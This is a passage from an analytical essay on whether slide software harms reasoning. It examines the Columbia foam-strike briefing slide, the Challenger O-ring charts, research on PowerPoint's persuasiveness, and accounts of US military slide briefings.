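> The foam is far larger than anything we have tested, but we expect a shallower hole than Crater predicts, because Crater has overpredicted before and leaves out the strong lower layer of the tile.

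This is still a bad argument, but a reader can see what is wrong with it. Anyone who asked what was used in the tests that Crater overpredicted would have learned that the test pieces were tiny. The slide puts Crater's record and the size of the foam in separate branches and leaves out the strong lower layer, so a reader could find the difference in size but not the team's reasons for discounting it.

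Short bullets could also have conveyed the warning. In the discussion on Tufte's website, an advertising writer named David Glover proposed three: the tests used small pieces, the foam that hit Columbia was far larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." Glover's version is clearer than Boeing's, but he badly underestimated the slide's most important number, putting the foam at only 10 to 20 times the size of the test pieces.

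### What McCormack told the managers

The Mission Management Team met at eight, an hour after the briefing. McCormack summarised the findings aloud, without the slides. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said that the foam might have done significant damage to the tiles, but that the thermal analysis did not point to a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty in all this", including the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. He didn't mention that Crater had never been tested on anything nearly as large as the foam.

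The transcript shows how the remaining doubt disappeared. McCormack said, "we do not see any kind of safety of flight issue here yet". He said "yet" because the engineers had one more case to run and might still find something. Ham left out that word when she restated his view as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission", and McCormack replied, "Right." Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert whom the managers trusted, then said he thought the flight was safe, though some people listening by telephone couldn't hear him. Nobody asked a technical question or requested a written analysis, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

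According to page 201 of the Board's report, the engineers presented their analysis as incomplete and uncertain, but McCormack took it as rigorous and quantitative. The Board says the headings, arrangement and bullet sizes on the key slide "served to highlight what management already believed", and that the assumptions and uncertainties were lost when he summarized the briefing aloud. The transcript suggests this last point is slightly overstated, because McCormack did tell the managers that there was uncertainty. But he left out the most important reason for it, so they could treat it as the ordinary doubt that surrounds any estimate.

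A better title might have helped. Someone who has an hour to reduce a long presentation to a few sentences will probably rely on its headings, and a heading about Crater's limits would have been harder to leave out. But McCormack also heard the warning at the briefing, where the engineers stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater on a piece hundreds of times larger than the standard one in Boeing's database.

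McCormack's case is some evidence that lists make faulty reasoning harder to notice (the reading claim), and perhaps that structured layout makes work look better than it is (the impression claim). We can't tell which claim explains his case, or how much the layout mattered. Numbers from an official computer model may look rigorous in any format, and he had already heard other people at NASA play down the strike.

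### How much did the accident board blame slides?

In the box on page 191, the Board writes that information is "inevitably lost" when engineers condense an analysis to fit a slide or a standard form, and that a senior manager might easily read the Boeing slide without realising that lives were at stake. The Board was also surprised to receive similar slides from NASA officials in place of technical reports. It says that "the endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers" illustrates NASA's problematic methods of technical communication.

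Slides nevertheless play a small part in the Board's explanation of the accident. The Board doesn't mention them in its formal statement of the organisational causes, which lists years of tight budgets, schedule pressure, reliance on past success in place of sound engineering, barriers that blocked safety information, and an informal chain of command that operated outside the rules. The Board names the weak connection between the Debris Assessment Team and the managers as the "single most compelling reason" for the poor communication about the foam. The team had no clear place in the organisation and little guidance beyond a deadline.

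Harris goes further than the Board. He calls the slide "pivotal" in the executives' failure to grasp the danger, and writes that they drew "unintended conclusions" from the engineers' bullet points. This is only partly right, because the engineers had also concluded that their limited analysis did not show a threat to the flight. Some of those at the briefing thought that management heard a stronger conclusion, that the analysis had proved there was no threat. The managers seem to have missed that an analysis may find no danger because it is too weak to detect it.

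By the time Harris was writing, NASA sometimes banned PowerPoint briefings and required narrative papers for some technical reports. Ralph Roe, who headed a new engineering and safety centre at the agency, told him that writing things out in full adds "some rigor", and that the executives would probably have understood the findings better if the engineers had described them in detail. During the flight, Roe had run the shuttle vehicle's engineering office, and a log names him as one of three managers who saw no need for photographs. His involvement gives his opinion some weight, but it is also more comfortable for a manager to blame the slides than the decision not to get photographs.

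The Return to Flight Task Group, which reviewed NASA's preparations for flying the shuttle again, repeated the complaint in its final report of 2005. Its members objected to seeing engineering work in PowerPoint decks and preferred technical reports. So NASA had kept the habit after the accident, and two groups of experienced reviewers had found slides inadequate for checking its work. This is good evidence that slides make poor engineering records, but weaker evidence about the briefing of 24 January, since a reviewer checking a calculation months later needs a different document from a manager who has to report to his superiors within the hour.

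### Norman's reply

The design specialist Don Norman disagrees with Tufte in *In Defense of PowerPoint*, an essay he began in January 2004. Norman agrees that the slide was almost incomprehensible, but he thinks the mistake came earlier, when the experts decided that the foam had probably not done serious damage. They then emphasised what they thought important and put the rest in small type, which he considers the proper way to present a recommendation. He writes, "The slide did not lead to their conclusion: the slide reflected their conclusion." He takes the slide's last line as a sign of honesty, because people trying to deceive their audience would have left it out.

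Norman is right about the order of events. The team had discounted Crater's alarming result before anyone presented it to McCormack, so the slide can't have caused that error. There is also no sign that writing in bullets let the engineers overlook the size of the foam, since they knew about it, wrote it down and talked about it. They did leave reasoning off the slide, but they had already done that reasoning elsewhere, and done it badly. These facts count against using the case as evidence that lists let writers leave out reasoning.

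They also made the same mistake in prose. On 26 January Rocha, a careful engineer who had pressed for photographs, emailed his managers about the one case that had still been open, a possible hit near the landing gear door. He wrote in full sentences and used "though" twice to concede that the heat might do some damage, but he accepted that there was no danger to the flight. He named Crater as one of the tools behind this result but did not mention the size of its test pieces, which McCormack had also left out of his summary. Writing in connected prose did not prevent the omission, although a technical report, being longer than an email, might have had room for the caveat.

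Norman is less convincing on why that fact was at the bottom of the slide. He assumes that the engineers had considered it and dismissed it as unimportant. But according to the Board, they stressed it at the briefing as one of the main uncertainties. If so, the slide did not reflect their view accurately. They told McCormack aloud that the model was being used far outside its tested range, while the slide's title gave the opposite impression.

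He also accuses Tufte of hindsight, because the line that should have worried everyone is easy to find once we know that Columbia was lost. This is a fair objection to the attention that one line of one slide has received, when the engineers and managers exchanged many other messages during the flight. It is less fair as an objection to the criticism itself, because anyone could have seen on 24 January, without knowing how the flight would end, that tests on 3-cubic-inch pieces gave little evidence about a piece of 1,920 cubic inches. The engineers had also wanted photographs for days because they didn't trust their predictions.

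Tufte wrongly writes in his notes on the slide, which the Board printed, that damage to the protective tiles destroyed Columbia. The Board found that the foam had made a hole in one of the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, and that hot gas entered there during re-entry and melted the structure inside. Tufte's mistake is understandable, because he wrote his analysis in March 2003, months before the Board reported. The slide was about the tiles, so it dealt with the wrong part of the wing. Even if the engineers had described Crater's limits perfectly, they would have told McCormack nothing about the carbon panels, which the briefing mostly ignored. An honest slide about the tiles could have helped only indirectly, by persuading managers that the engineers were guessing and needed pictures of the whole wing.

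Even with a clearer slide, managers would have had to reverse a decision. Ham had called off the approach to the military on 22 January, two days before anyone showed McCormack the slide. On the 23rd, a flight director had written to the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". At the meeting on the 24th, the managers heard about this reassurance before they heard McCormack's summary of the analysis. NASA normally expected people to show that a flight was safe, but the engineers had to show that this one was unsafe. A slide that read "We don't know" might well have failed to show that too.

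So the slide probably did help to hide the danger from McCormack, and through him from the managers, but it had little to do with their decision not to look at the wing. At most, it was a missed late chance to change their minds. The engineers missed another when they abandoned a separate slide with a request for photographs. They abandoned it because managers had already refused, not because the request wouldn't fit into bullets.

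### The earlier quarrel over Challenger

Tufte had blamed a poor presentation for a shuttle disaster before. On the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch because they feared that cold weather would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Tufte argued that the engineers had the evidence to prove their point but displayed it badly. None of the charts they sent to NASA compared the damage on earlier flights with the temperature at launch. In a graph Tufte drew to do this, damage rises as temperature falls, and the forecast for the next morning is far colder than any earlier launch.

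Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly, David Hoeker and Stefan Young answered Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that the engineers didn't have all the temperatures he plotted, that he mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and that his measure of damage tracked the wrong effect. If they are right, the engineers could not have drawn his graph that night, and it would have misrepresented their argument anyway. Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers, so he was defending his own conduct. But the Board, which compares the two accidents at length, supports his main point. It found that the shuttle programme had never produced good data on how cold affected the O-rings, and it quotes Boisjoly's admission that he "had no data to quantify it".

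The Board's account also makes it hard to believe that a muddled chart hid the engineers' conclusion. They had recommended against launching, and the NASA managers on the call understood them well enough to object. One asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and a senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers voted to reverse the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote.

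## Is slide software at fault, or the people who use it?

Tufte used the Columbia slide to support a much wider argument. In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, revised in 2006, he argues that the program imposes its own style on every user and that this style discourages serious thought. If he is right, training presenters can only partly solve the problem, and organisations that care about their reasoning should use something else. If the fault lies with presenters, as his opponents argue, a ban would achieve little because the same people would give equally poor talks without slides.

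### Tufte's case against the program

Tufte thinks slides hold far too little. Presenters have to spread their material over many of them, and the audience sees only one at a time. In *PowerPoint Is Evil*, an essay for *Wired*, he takes a table of survival rates for 24 cancers, with 196 numbers and 57 words. A reader can compare any two of the cancers on the same page. In PowerPoint's templates, the same figures fill six slides and take up 2.9 times the area of the table. To compare numbers on two different slides, the audience has to remember one set while looking at the other.

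Tufte also objects to deep hierarchies of bullets, like the six levels on the Columbia slide, because they let presenters bury information, by accident or on purpose. He dislikes the manner of the sales pitch and would rather presenters behaved like good teachers, who explain, give evidence and take questions. He later wrote on his website that the pamphlet was also about "the intellectual and moral failures of the pitch culture".

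The obvious reply to that remark is that people in a pitch culture will presumably pitch with whatever tool they have. Tufte answers this in a postscript quoted on PolicyViz, a website about presenting data. He accepts that the presenter is responsible for a poor presentation, but insists that the program has an "inherent defect". Otherwise, he argues, nearly all PowerPoint users would have to be "lightweights" and nearly all users of other methods would not, which he finds laughable.

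People use different formats for different jobs. The same manager may write a careful report in March and a thin set of slides in April because the slides are for a twenty-minute meeting at which nobody wants the details. Neither the program nor the manager's ability would then explain the difference. To rule out the job as the cause, a researcher would have to give people the same job and randomly choose who uses PowerPoint.

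Tufte describes his evidence as several thousand slides, five case studies and "extensive quantitative comparisons" with other ways of presenting information. The PolicyViz post criticises him for never listing the slides, suggests that they may have come from PowerPoint manuals, and says it is unclear what the comparisons were. The last criticism is a little unfair, because Tufte explained one comparison on his website when a reader challenged it. He had counted the characters on printed pages and screens. By this measure, slides used as paper documents carry 2% to 10% as much text as pages of best-selling non-fiction, and popular news sites show 10 to 15 times as much as a screen in slide format. The reader pointed out that a web page has no fixed size, and that Google News had filled more than four sheets when he printed it. Tufte answered that even with the large type he disliked, the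 difference would still be about fivefold.

So the gap is probably real, but characters per page are a poor measure of thought, since a telephone directory would score higher than most works of philosophy. Tufte has a good reason to compare printed pages with slides, even if the comparison seems odd for slides that people read from the back of a room. He made it in a section about slides that companies hand out as reports or publish on screens. Nobody stands beside these to explain them, and their readers do get much less information than readers of a printed page.

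Tufte's other evidence is weaker. The cancer slides show how badly a table can turn out in PowerPoint's templates, but not what presenters usually do with tables. He picked the case studies himself, and none of his evidence compares the same people presenting the same material with and without the program. He also concedes, in a passage his critic David Farkas quotes, that PowerPoint helps the very worst presenters and "probably doesn't cause much damage" to first-rate ones. If so, the harm must fall mainly on the people in between. Clifford Nass thought that good lecturers lost something too, and said that the program raised the floor and lowered the ceiling.

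### Talks and documents

Don Norman's main objection is that Tufte confuses listeners with readers. In *In Defense of PowerPoint*, he says that a speaker really needs three documents:

- private notes, which remind the speaker what to say
- slides, which illustrate the main points and may need no words at all
- a handout with the data, references and details, for people to study later

In Norman's view, a speaker who drearily reads out bullet after bullet has projected their private notes. He is equally impatient with the alternative he thinks Tufte wants. Tufte contrasts the usual advice to keep slides sparse with a 1662 table of deaths in London, which has 1,855 data points on one page. Norman can barely read the table in his own chair in good light, and a listener who stops to puzzle over one like it will miss what the speaker says next.

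This disposes of part of the quarrel. Norman accepts Tufte's advice for handouts, and most of what Tufte admires is meant for readers. But many organisations don't produce three documents. A management consultant who wrote to Tufte's website said that his firm uses nothing but PowerPoint for presentations and prefers it for reports too, in the belief that clients are more likely to consult slides than a long report. One file then serves as the speaker's notes, the display and the permanent record. Norman would call this a misuse of the tool, and it is, but it is also a very convenient one. He admits that he seldom provides handouts himself, although he thinks he should. (He also discloses that Microsoft is a client of his, though he has no connection with the PowerPoint team.)

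Cliff Atkinson interviewed Norman and four others for *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*. Atkinson is a presentation consultant whose book *Beyond Bullet Points* was published by Microsoft's publishing house, so he wasn't a neutral interviewer, though the book's title suggests he was critical of bullet points. Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist, told him that it makes no sense to call PowerPoint a bad method, because it is a medium that people can use well or badly, like books. Gene Zelazny, who directed visual communications for a large consulting firm, said that abolishing PowerPoint would be like blaming cars for the accidents that drivers cause.

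Zelazny's comparison with cars supports his argument less than he supposes. Drivers cause most accidents, but engineers have still saved many lives by changing the cars. Similarly, a template that opens with a heading and a row of bullets could increase the number of bad slides, even though every presenter is free to delete it. Whether it does depends on what people do on average, which Mayer's distinction between a medium and a method doesn't settle.

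Robert Horn, a political scientist at Stanford, gave Atkinson the most useful answer, because he agrees with half of Tufte's case. He accepts that it is hard to show causes and effects in a bullet list, and that overlooking causes is dangerous. He thinks Shaw and colleagues explained this better in their article on 3M. But he says the same thing happens "as much on paper as in PowerPoint". If so, the fault lies in the list, and a company that banned PowerPoint would still have the problem in its memos. Athel Cornish-Bowden made a similar point on Tufte's website. He disliked PowerPoint and had switched to Keynote, Apple's equivalent (which Tufte also uses, according to PolicyViz), but found it just as easy to fill slides with bullets there.

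Horn also thinks Tufte forgets the speaker. Tufte criticised the bullet "Correlation is not causation" as too short to be accurate. Horn replies that a presenter would explain it aloud, and that a fuller version, "Empirically observed covariation is a necessary but not sufficient condition for causality", would fit on a slide anyway. It would fit, but that doesn't tell us whether presenters tend to write the long version or the short one.

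### How the edge of a slide changes an argument

David Farkas, a professor of technical communication, takes up a similar question in *Managing Three Mediation Effects that Influence PowerPoint Deck Authoring* (2009). He rejects Tufte's thesis and notes that PowerPoint allows nine levels of bullets but doesn't push anyone to use them. But he doesn't think the program is neutral either. Readers hardly notice when text in a report runs from one page to the next, whereas a slide has a fixed boundary, and authors feel that its content should be complete. He describes several ways this affects what they write.

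The simplest is cutting. An author whose bullet runs just over a line may delete "somewhat" or "partly" to make it fit, or merge two bullets, or drop one. Such words look expendable, but the statement may be false without them. Farkas grants that trimming sometimes improves the wording, and says that authors always know when they are doing it. Cutting bears more on the reading claim, because the audience never learns that there was a qualification. It isn't the failure that the writing claim describes, since the author has already thought of the qualification.

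The next effect he describes is easier for authors to miss. Suppose an estate agent is preparing a talk for people who want to sell their homes without an agent. The agent plans a slide on the problems they will face: extra time and effort, legal trouble, and a slow sale. The supporting points don't all fit, so the agent starts a second slide titled "You must be prepared for a slow sale". This looks tidier, but now every seller seems to face a slow sale, when the agent meant that it was a drawback of selling without an agent.

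The agent will probably correct this when speaking. But Farkas suspects that someone who is still working out their ideas and rehearses from slides like these may end up believing what is on them. That would be a more serious version of the writing claim, because the format would change the writer's reasoning rather than just let the writer skip some of it. He offers this only as a possibility, and he invented the estate agent. He does admit that he nearly made the same mistake. He wanted to illustrate one of five bullets about Tufte's arguments with a large photograph, and considered making that bullet a slide title to free up space, but then saw that it would no longer look like one of Tufte's arguments.

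The remaining effect comes from PowerPoint's standard layouts, however careful the author is. All the slide titles look alike, so they don't show which topics belong under others. Farkas describes a set of slides on the ethics of research with human subjects. Respect is an ethical principle, informed consent is part of respect, and a waiver of consent is one type of consent. Each gets a title in the same large type, so a listener may take the waiver for a principle. Tufte makes a different complaint, that single slides have too many levels.

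Farkas suggests remedies for these problems. Authors can continue a list on a second slide with the same title and a number. They can show an outline at the start, or write titles that name the larger subject, such as "Informed consent by waiver". He also mentions that PowerPoint 2007 added commands to split text between two slides, which make the estate agent's mistake somewhat less likely. If Microsoft could reduce the problem by adding commands, the software must have contributed to it, but the defect was hardly inherent in slide software.

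This middle position is more believable than either extreme, but Farkas doesn't measure how often any of these things happen. He points out that when text barely fits on a slide, we may wonder what the author removed, but we can't know.

### The football recruit and the jurors

Other researchers have compared PowerPoint with older methods, mostly in their own classrooms. *Does a presentation's medium affect its message?* (Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn, 2017) collects the results. Of 28 studies of students' performance, 17 found no difference between PowerPoint and traditional lectures, nine found better performance with PowerPoint and two found better performance with traditional lectures. The results on students' preferences were more consistent, with 21 of 26 studies finding that students preferred PowerPoint.

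This is evidence against the view that the program ruins lectures, but it has little bearing on the three claims about lists, because in many of the studies the "traditional" lecturer used an overhead projector and could have put the same bullets on transparencies. The methods were also poor. Moulton and colleagues found that in 82% of the wider group of studies they examined, the researchers had studied their own teaching or their own students. No study in that group randomly assigned presenters to a format.

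Rosanna Guadagno, Jill Sundie and two colleagues tested something closer to the impression claim in an experiment published in 2013. They showed 116 people favourable statistics about a football recruit and asked how well he would do. Some read a typed summary, some saw charts on printed PowerPoint slides, and some clicked through animated slides on a computer. About half knew a lot about football and the rest were novices. Frost (2013), writing for Sundie's university, reported that overall, people rated the recruit more highly the more sophisticated the technology was. This was mainly because of the novices, who gave their highest ratings after the animated slides and their lowest after the typed summary.

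Experienced fans who saw the animated charts gave slightly higher ratings than other experienced fans, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many people know a different version, reported in *The New Yorker* and later in a column for *Inc.* by Geoffrey James, in which the animation swayed experienced fans as much as novices and raised both groups' ratings to 6 out of 7. PolicyViz found that this was wrong after getting the paper through one of its authors, Robert Cialdini.

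That doesn't prove that experts are immune. If the researchers divided 116 people about equally among six groups, each group had only 19 or so. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), which psychologists would call a large effect. The study could easily have missed a smaller one. All 24 women in the study were also novices, so the experts and novices differed in their mix of men and women as well as in their knowledge of football.

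With the novices, the experiment supports the impression claim, at least for charts and animation. The comparison with the typed summary is weaker evidence, because charts may simply have helped people who didn't know what the statistics meant. That explanation doesn't account as easily for animated charts doing better than printed ones. However, the PolicyViz post notes that the paper doesn't specify how the charts were animated, and that showing one set of figures at a time might make a chart easier to follow. The researchers didn't vary the use of bullets, and they used only one presentation, about one recruit.

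Sundie advised people in business who want to persuade a novice that "it can't hurt to go high tech". But it might well hurt the novice, and senior managers are often novices, since they have to judge the work of specialists whose methods they don't know.

Moulton and colleagues describe one other experiment on persuasion, in which Park and Feigenson showed mock jurors videos of lawyers arguing a liability case. Jurors found lawyers on both sides more persuasive, competent, credible and better prepared when they used PowerPoint than when they only spoke. Under the impression claim, a good layout can fake competence and preparation. But jurors also remembered more of what lawyers with slides said, and Park and Feigenson concluded that the slides worked partly by helping people think about the case. Again, the experiment used only two presentations, both made by researchers who expected slides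 to help.

### PowerPoint against Prezi and plain speech

Moulton and colleagues designed their own experiments to avoid these weaknesses, and came much closer to a proper test of Tufte's argument. They recruited 146 people, most of them students, and randomly assigned each to PowerPoint, Prezi, or plain speech without visual aids. In Prezi, an author lays everything out on one large canvas, and the view pans and zooms between parts. The presenters played the marketing chief of a chain of shops that wanted to sell a clothing company's products. They studied the case for 30 minutes, prepared for 45, and spoke for about five minutes over Skype to people playing the company's board.

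Presenters were randomly assigned a format, so Tufte's "lightweights" should have been spread evenly across the groups. The audience rated PowerPoint talks about as effective as plain speech, with averages of 2.63 and 2.66 on a five-point scale. Prezi scored well above both, at about 3.3, although presenters and audience had said beforehand that they thought it was the least effective format.

In a second experiment, 1,069 people recruited online played the executives. Most watched one of 74 recordings of these talks, while a control group watched an unrelated video. All of them decided whether to take the offer.

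| What they watched | Accepted the offer |
|---|---|
| Prezi | 53.7% |
| PowerPoint | 49.8% |
| Speech only | 45.5% |
| Unrelated video | 37.5% |

PowerPoint's lead of about four points over plain speech isn't statistically significant. Given the group sizes, the results are consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about four points to an advantage of about thirteen, and the range is probably wider because many viewers saw the same few speakers. Slides may therefore persuade people a little better than speech does, or no better.

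Prezi paid for this research, according to PolicyViz. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the Prezi result, even though neither presenters nor audiences knew what the researchers were comparing. PolicyViz also notes that zooming may hold attention better in a small laptop window than in a room with a live speaker. The sponsor's interest matters less for the comparison between PowerPoint and speech, since Prezi had little reason to object if its rival did badly. James, the columnist who later misreported the football study, nevertheless reported the results under a headline calling PowerPoint "Worse Than Useless".

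The ratings give some support to the impression claim, mostly for Prezi. Viewers in the second experiment judged the Prezi presenters more knowledgeable than the others, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Yet when Moulton and colleagues gave the original presenters a multiple-choice test on the case, the three groups did equally well. The viewers seem to have mistaken a pleasing display for a well-informed speaker, though they may also have been responding to what those speakers chose to say. PowerPoint presenters got no such benefit. Viewers in both experiments did rate PowerPoint talks slightly higher than plain ones for organisation, as a critic of bullets would predict, but the differences didn't meet the researchers' strict statistical threshold. Those ratings may also be accurate, since a talk with slides may really be better organised.

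The experiments provide less evidence about the other two claims. Viewers identified reasons for and against the offer equally well whether they watched slides or a speaker alone, so there is no sign that the slides hid anything. But nobody had planted a fault for them to find, and Moulton and colleagues hesitate to conclude anything from the lack of a difference. On the writing claim, presenters who made slides understood the case as well as those who didn't, but they had learned the facts before they began composing.

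Nobody scored the quality of the presenters' arguments, and audience ratings can't replace such scores, because Tufte's complaint is that audiences accept weak arguments when they are presented on slides. A better test could use the recordings. Graders could read a transcript of each talk, with the words from any slides added as plain text, and score the reasoning without knowing which format the presenter had used.

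## What did slide briefings do to United States military planning?

Lieutenant Sam Nuxoll, a platoon leader in Iraq, said in 2009 that he spent more time making PowerPoint slides than on anything else. Small Wars Journal's *The TX Hammes PowerPoint Challenge (Essay Contest)* (2009) quotes him as saying that he had to make an illustrated slide whenever his soldiers inspected a water pump or he awarded a small grant. The American armed forces are therefore a good place to look for any damage slides do to an organisation's reasoning. But the evidence is testimony and case history, much of it from officers with strong opinions. Nobody seems to have compared plans made with slides against plans made without them.

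### How a staff briefs its commander

A commander's staff gathers information, works out the options and presents them. An information brief only informs the commander, while a decision brief asks for approval. *PowerPoint and Military Intelligence* (Rees, 2003) started a discussion on Tufte's website with a complaint about the Navy's morning intelligence slides. In that discussion, Ronald Chaney, a graphic designer on a Defense Department programme, described how experts supply the content to an officer, who briefs it up the chain of command in "words a colonel can understand". The colonel then needs a version for a general. Chaney's colleagues told him to leave out detail and, in a decision brief, to use only words that the boss would approve.

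A qualification can therefore disappear at several points, as it did between the Columbia engineers and the shuttle managers. This could also happen if everyone wrote memos, because the colonel would still shorten them for the general.

Slides took over work that staffs used to do with short papers or with maps under clear acetate. In some headquarters, they also began to replace the written operations order, which tells subordinates what to do. Holbo (2006) mocked military slides in a blog post, *PowerPoint Corrupts the Point Absolutely*. A reader called Steve, who evidently knew the Army well, replied that the order is too long for senior leaders to read instead. He said that the order for a division of about 15,000 soldiers runs to several hundred pages and covers everything from radio towers to the weather. An order for the invasion of Iraq might have run to a thousand pages, and the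 defense secretary might have had three hours to spend on it.

Ambition also led officers to make briefings longer and more elaborate. According to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2000), briefings had grown in twenty years from a dozen hand-drafted slides to more than 100, some with the sound of gunfire. Officers feared that a plainer briefing than their rivals' would hurt their careers, and that the general would ask about the one fact they had left out. Alex Summers, a former Air Force officer, recalled in the discussion Rees started that his team at the Air Force Academy got a C for an engineering presentation on an overhead projector. The instructor told them it wasn't "Professional"; another team had used presentation software. This seems to fit the impression claim, though a mark for a presentation may reasonably depend in part on how it looks.

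### What Hammes thinks commanders stopped doing

Hammes (2009), a retired Marine colonel, made the best-known attack on slide briefings in *Dumb-dumb bullets*, an essay for *Armed Forces Journal*. He argued that PowerPoint had changed who makes decisions, which decisions they make and how they make them.

In his account, staffs used to condense an issue into two or three pages. The commander took the paper home, often slept on it, and discussed it the next day with people who had also read it. Now the commander sits through a 20-minute presentation, allows five minutes for discussion and decides. The other staff officers in the room have often had only a five-minute summary on the way there.

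Papers also limited the number of decisions commanders made. Most took on no more than three or four a day, because they had to read and think about each one. Commanders don't have to prepare for a briefing, so an energetic one can fill the day with half-hour slots. Hammes says such commanders find enough decisions to fill those slots by taking over choices that belong to their subordinates.

He also regrets the loss of a written record of decisions. Officials used to initial a paper to approve or reject it, and often wrote their reasons in the margin. With slides, he says, people may find out only later that they agreed to different things, as could happen with 3M's vague plans. The National Security Archive, a private research group, has published slides from the 2002 Iraq briefings for President Bush and his advisers, but they don't show what the speakers said.

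Hammes's essay also suggests that full sentences on slides may improve the writer's reasoning without helping the audience. He grants that briefers who put whole paragraphs on their slides think more clearly as a result, but he believes the practice still fails. The audience races to finish reading before the senior officer does, while the briefer reads aloud at no more than half the audience's reading speed. The remaining problem is timing rather than bullet points, as it was with the most crowded slide he remembers, which had up to 90 pieces of information and stayed on the screen for little more than a minute.

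This all rests on Hammes's own experience, and he gives no count of papers or decisions. Cause and effect may also be reversed, with commanders turning to slides because they already had too many decisions to make. Hammes calls lack of time an excuse, and says that people too busy to prepare are making too many decisions. He may well be right, but if so, banning slides would leave overloaded commanders with papers they have no time to read.

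Other officers support the writing claim more directly. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training command, said that people "start making slides before they know what problem" they are trying to solve. ClearanceJobs (2019) quotes him in defence of the software, on the grounds that many people struggle to write a coherent one-page paper anyway. Mike Shekleton, commenting on the Small Wars Journal essay, admitted that he used to think in terms of an empty set of slides and then fill in the details, until a graduate school professor got him to stop.

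Shekleton also remembered an operations officer who insisted on planning an operation of several days with a slide template for seizing an airfield, which takes a few hours. Shekleton pleaded with him for hours but couldn't change his mind. This is better evidence than most complaints about PowerPoint, because a written order was available and the officer thought it inferior. But Shekleton doesn't report whether using the template made the plan worse.

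### The orders for Iraq

Thomas Ricks tells the most famous story of this kind in *Fiasco* (2006), his history of the Iraq war. Lieutenant General David McKiernan led the ground forces in the 2003 invasion under General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region. In the passage Holbo reprints, McKiernan can't get Franks to state explicitly what he wants done, how and why. Instead, Franks passes on slides he has already shown to Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary.

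McKiernan describes first-hand how his headquarters received slides in place of an order or a plan, and says that "nobody wants to plan against PowerPoint slides." He calls the practice frustrating, but in the quoted passage he doesn't say that it caused any unit to make a mistake.

Ricks writes that to "some military professionals" the reliance on slides captured the essence of Rumsfeld's amateurish approach to war planning. He quotes one of them, the retired colonel Andrew Bacevich, who thought it "the height of recklessness" to substitute slides for formal orders. This was Bacevich's opinion, not an eyewitness account of Franks's headquarters.

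Ricks also reproduces a slide on "Phase IV", the reconstruction of Iraq. It consists largely of arrows and vague terms, including "Aimed Pressure to Achieve the End-State Over Time". A planner would have needed to know who would run the police, with how many people and from what date. The Small Wars Journal essay says the slide is short on such details, but notes that there were other slides. From one slide we can't tell whether the staff had failed to work out the details or had left them off.

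Steve, the reader of Holbo's blog, objected that the Army still writes orders and uses slides only to brief its leaders. This explains why Franks would show slides to Rumsfeld, but not why he sent the same slides to McKiernan, who had to move the troops. Don Norman's distinction between talks and documents fits this case, because Franks could answer Rumsfeld's questions in person, while McKiernan had to plan from the slides. The story is therefore good evidence that slides make poor orders, but weaker evidence against bullet lists, since the slide that Ricks prints is a diagram.

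### Two generals and a bowl of spaghetti

In April 2010, Elisabeth Bumiller of *The New York Times* reported that senior officers were turning against PowerPoint. Her article's most famous line, "PowerPoint makes us stupid," came from General James Mattis of the Marines. Tufte quotes the article at length on his website, but Mattis gives no reason for his claim in that passage.

Brigadier General H. R. McMaster told Bumiller that PowerPoint "can create the illusion of understanding and the illusion of control", and that some problems are "not bullet-izable". He objected most to rigid lists, such as lists of a conflict's causes, that ignore how political, economic and ethnic forces affect one another. He said that officers who leave out these forces start to treat a war as a matter of picking targets. His objection repeats the old complaint that lists don't specify how their items are related,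 but in military planning this omission may lead an officer to send soldiers to the wrong place.

Major Mike Sullivan, an American adviser to the Iraqi army, gave an example of the illusion McMaster had in mind. He said that he had gone to Iraq in 2004 with the wrong attitude, and thought he understood the country because he had seen PowerPoint slides, "but I really didn't." A short book might have misled him too, but he is more convincing than officers who complain about other people's slides because he was describing his own mistake.

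McMaster banned PowerPoint presentations in 2005 when he led the operation to secure the Iraqi city of Tal Afar. Bumiller calls the operation successful, but there is no way to tell how much the ban contributed. She also writes that nobody was blaming PowerPoint for the mistakes of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The article became famous for a diagram of American strategy in Afghanistan, whose lines were so tangled that Bumiller compared it to a bowl of spaghetti. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces there, joked, "When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war." Ken Houghton, a blogger quoted in The Week's *The U.S. military's PowerPoint addiction*, replied that anyone who found the diagram too complicated should not be overseeing the war. Tim Smith, in the discussion on Tufte's website, thought the diagram made its point perfectly and looked nothing like most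 PowerPoint slides.

The diagram's defenders have a case, because it was supposed to show complexity and it includes the connections that a bullet list omits. McMaster didn't consider it the worst kind of slide either. But a commander who sees a hundred connections still doesn't know which matter most, and a speaker can hardly explain them all in half an hour.

### Colours in place of numbers

The United States Central Command, which ran the war in Iraq, produced a more ordinary slide in 2006, titled "Iraq: I&W of Civil Conflict". ("I&W" apparently stands for "indications and warnings".) *The New York Times* reported on the leaked slide that November. A coloured bar running from peace to chaos showed the state of the country at that time, the week before, and before the bombing of a shrine in Samarra. The slide listed 14 signs of civil conflict below the bar, each with a coloured shape that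 rated it as routine, irregular, significant or critical.

Tufte objects that such codes discard quantities. If, for example, a staff coloured assassinations yellow up to 50 a week and red above that, a rise from 10 to 49 would change nothing on the slide, while a rise from 49 to 51 would look like a crisis. Readers of the leaked slide couldn't see the figures or the boundaries between colours. Tufte noticed a green "routine" mark beside "unorganized spontaneous mass civil conflict", and suspected that chaos had come to look normal because the staff was comparing one week with the next. He recommended tables like those newspapers print for sports results, with several numbers for each item, and small graphs covering a year.

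Others in the discussion found the wording just as unclear. Alan Jacobs pointed to a downward arrow beside an item about mass desertion from the Iraqi forces. The arrow could mean that fewer soldiers were deserting or that the problem was getting worse. Another item was the single word "Governance", rated significant.

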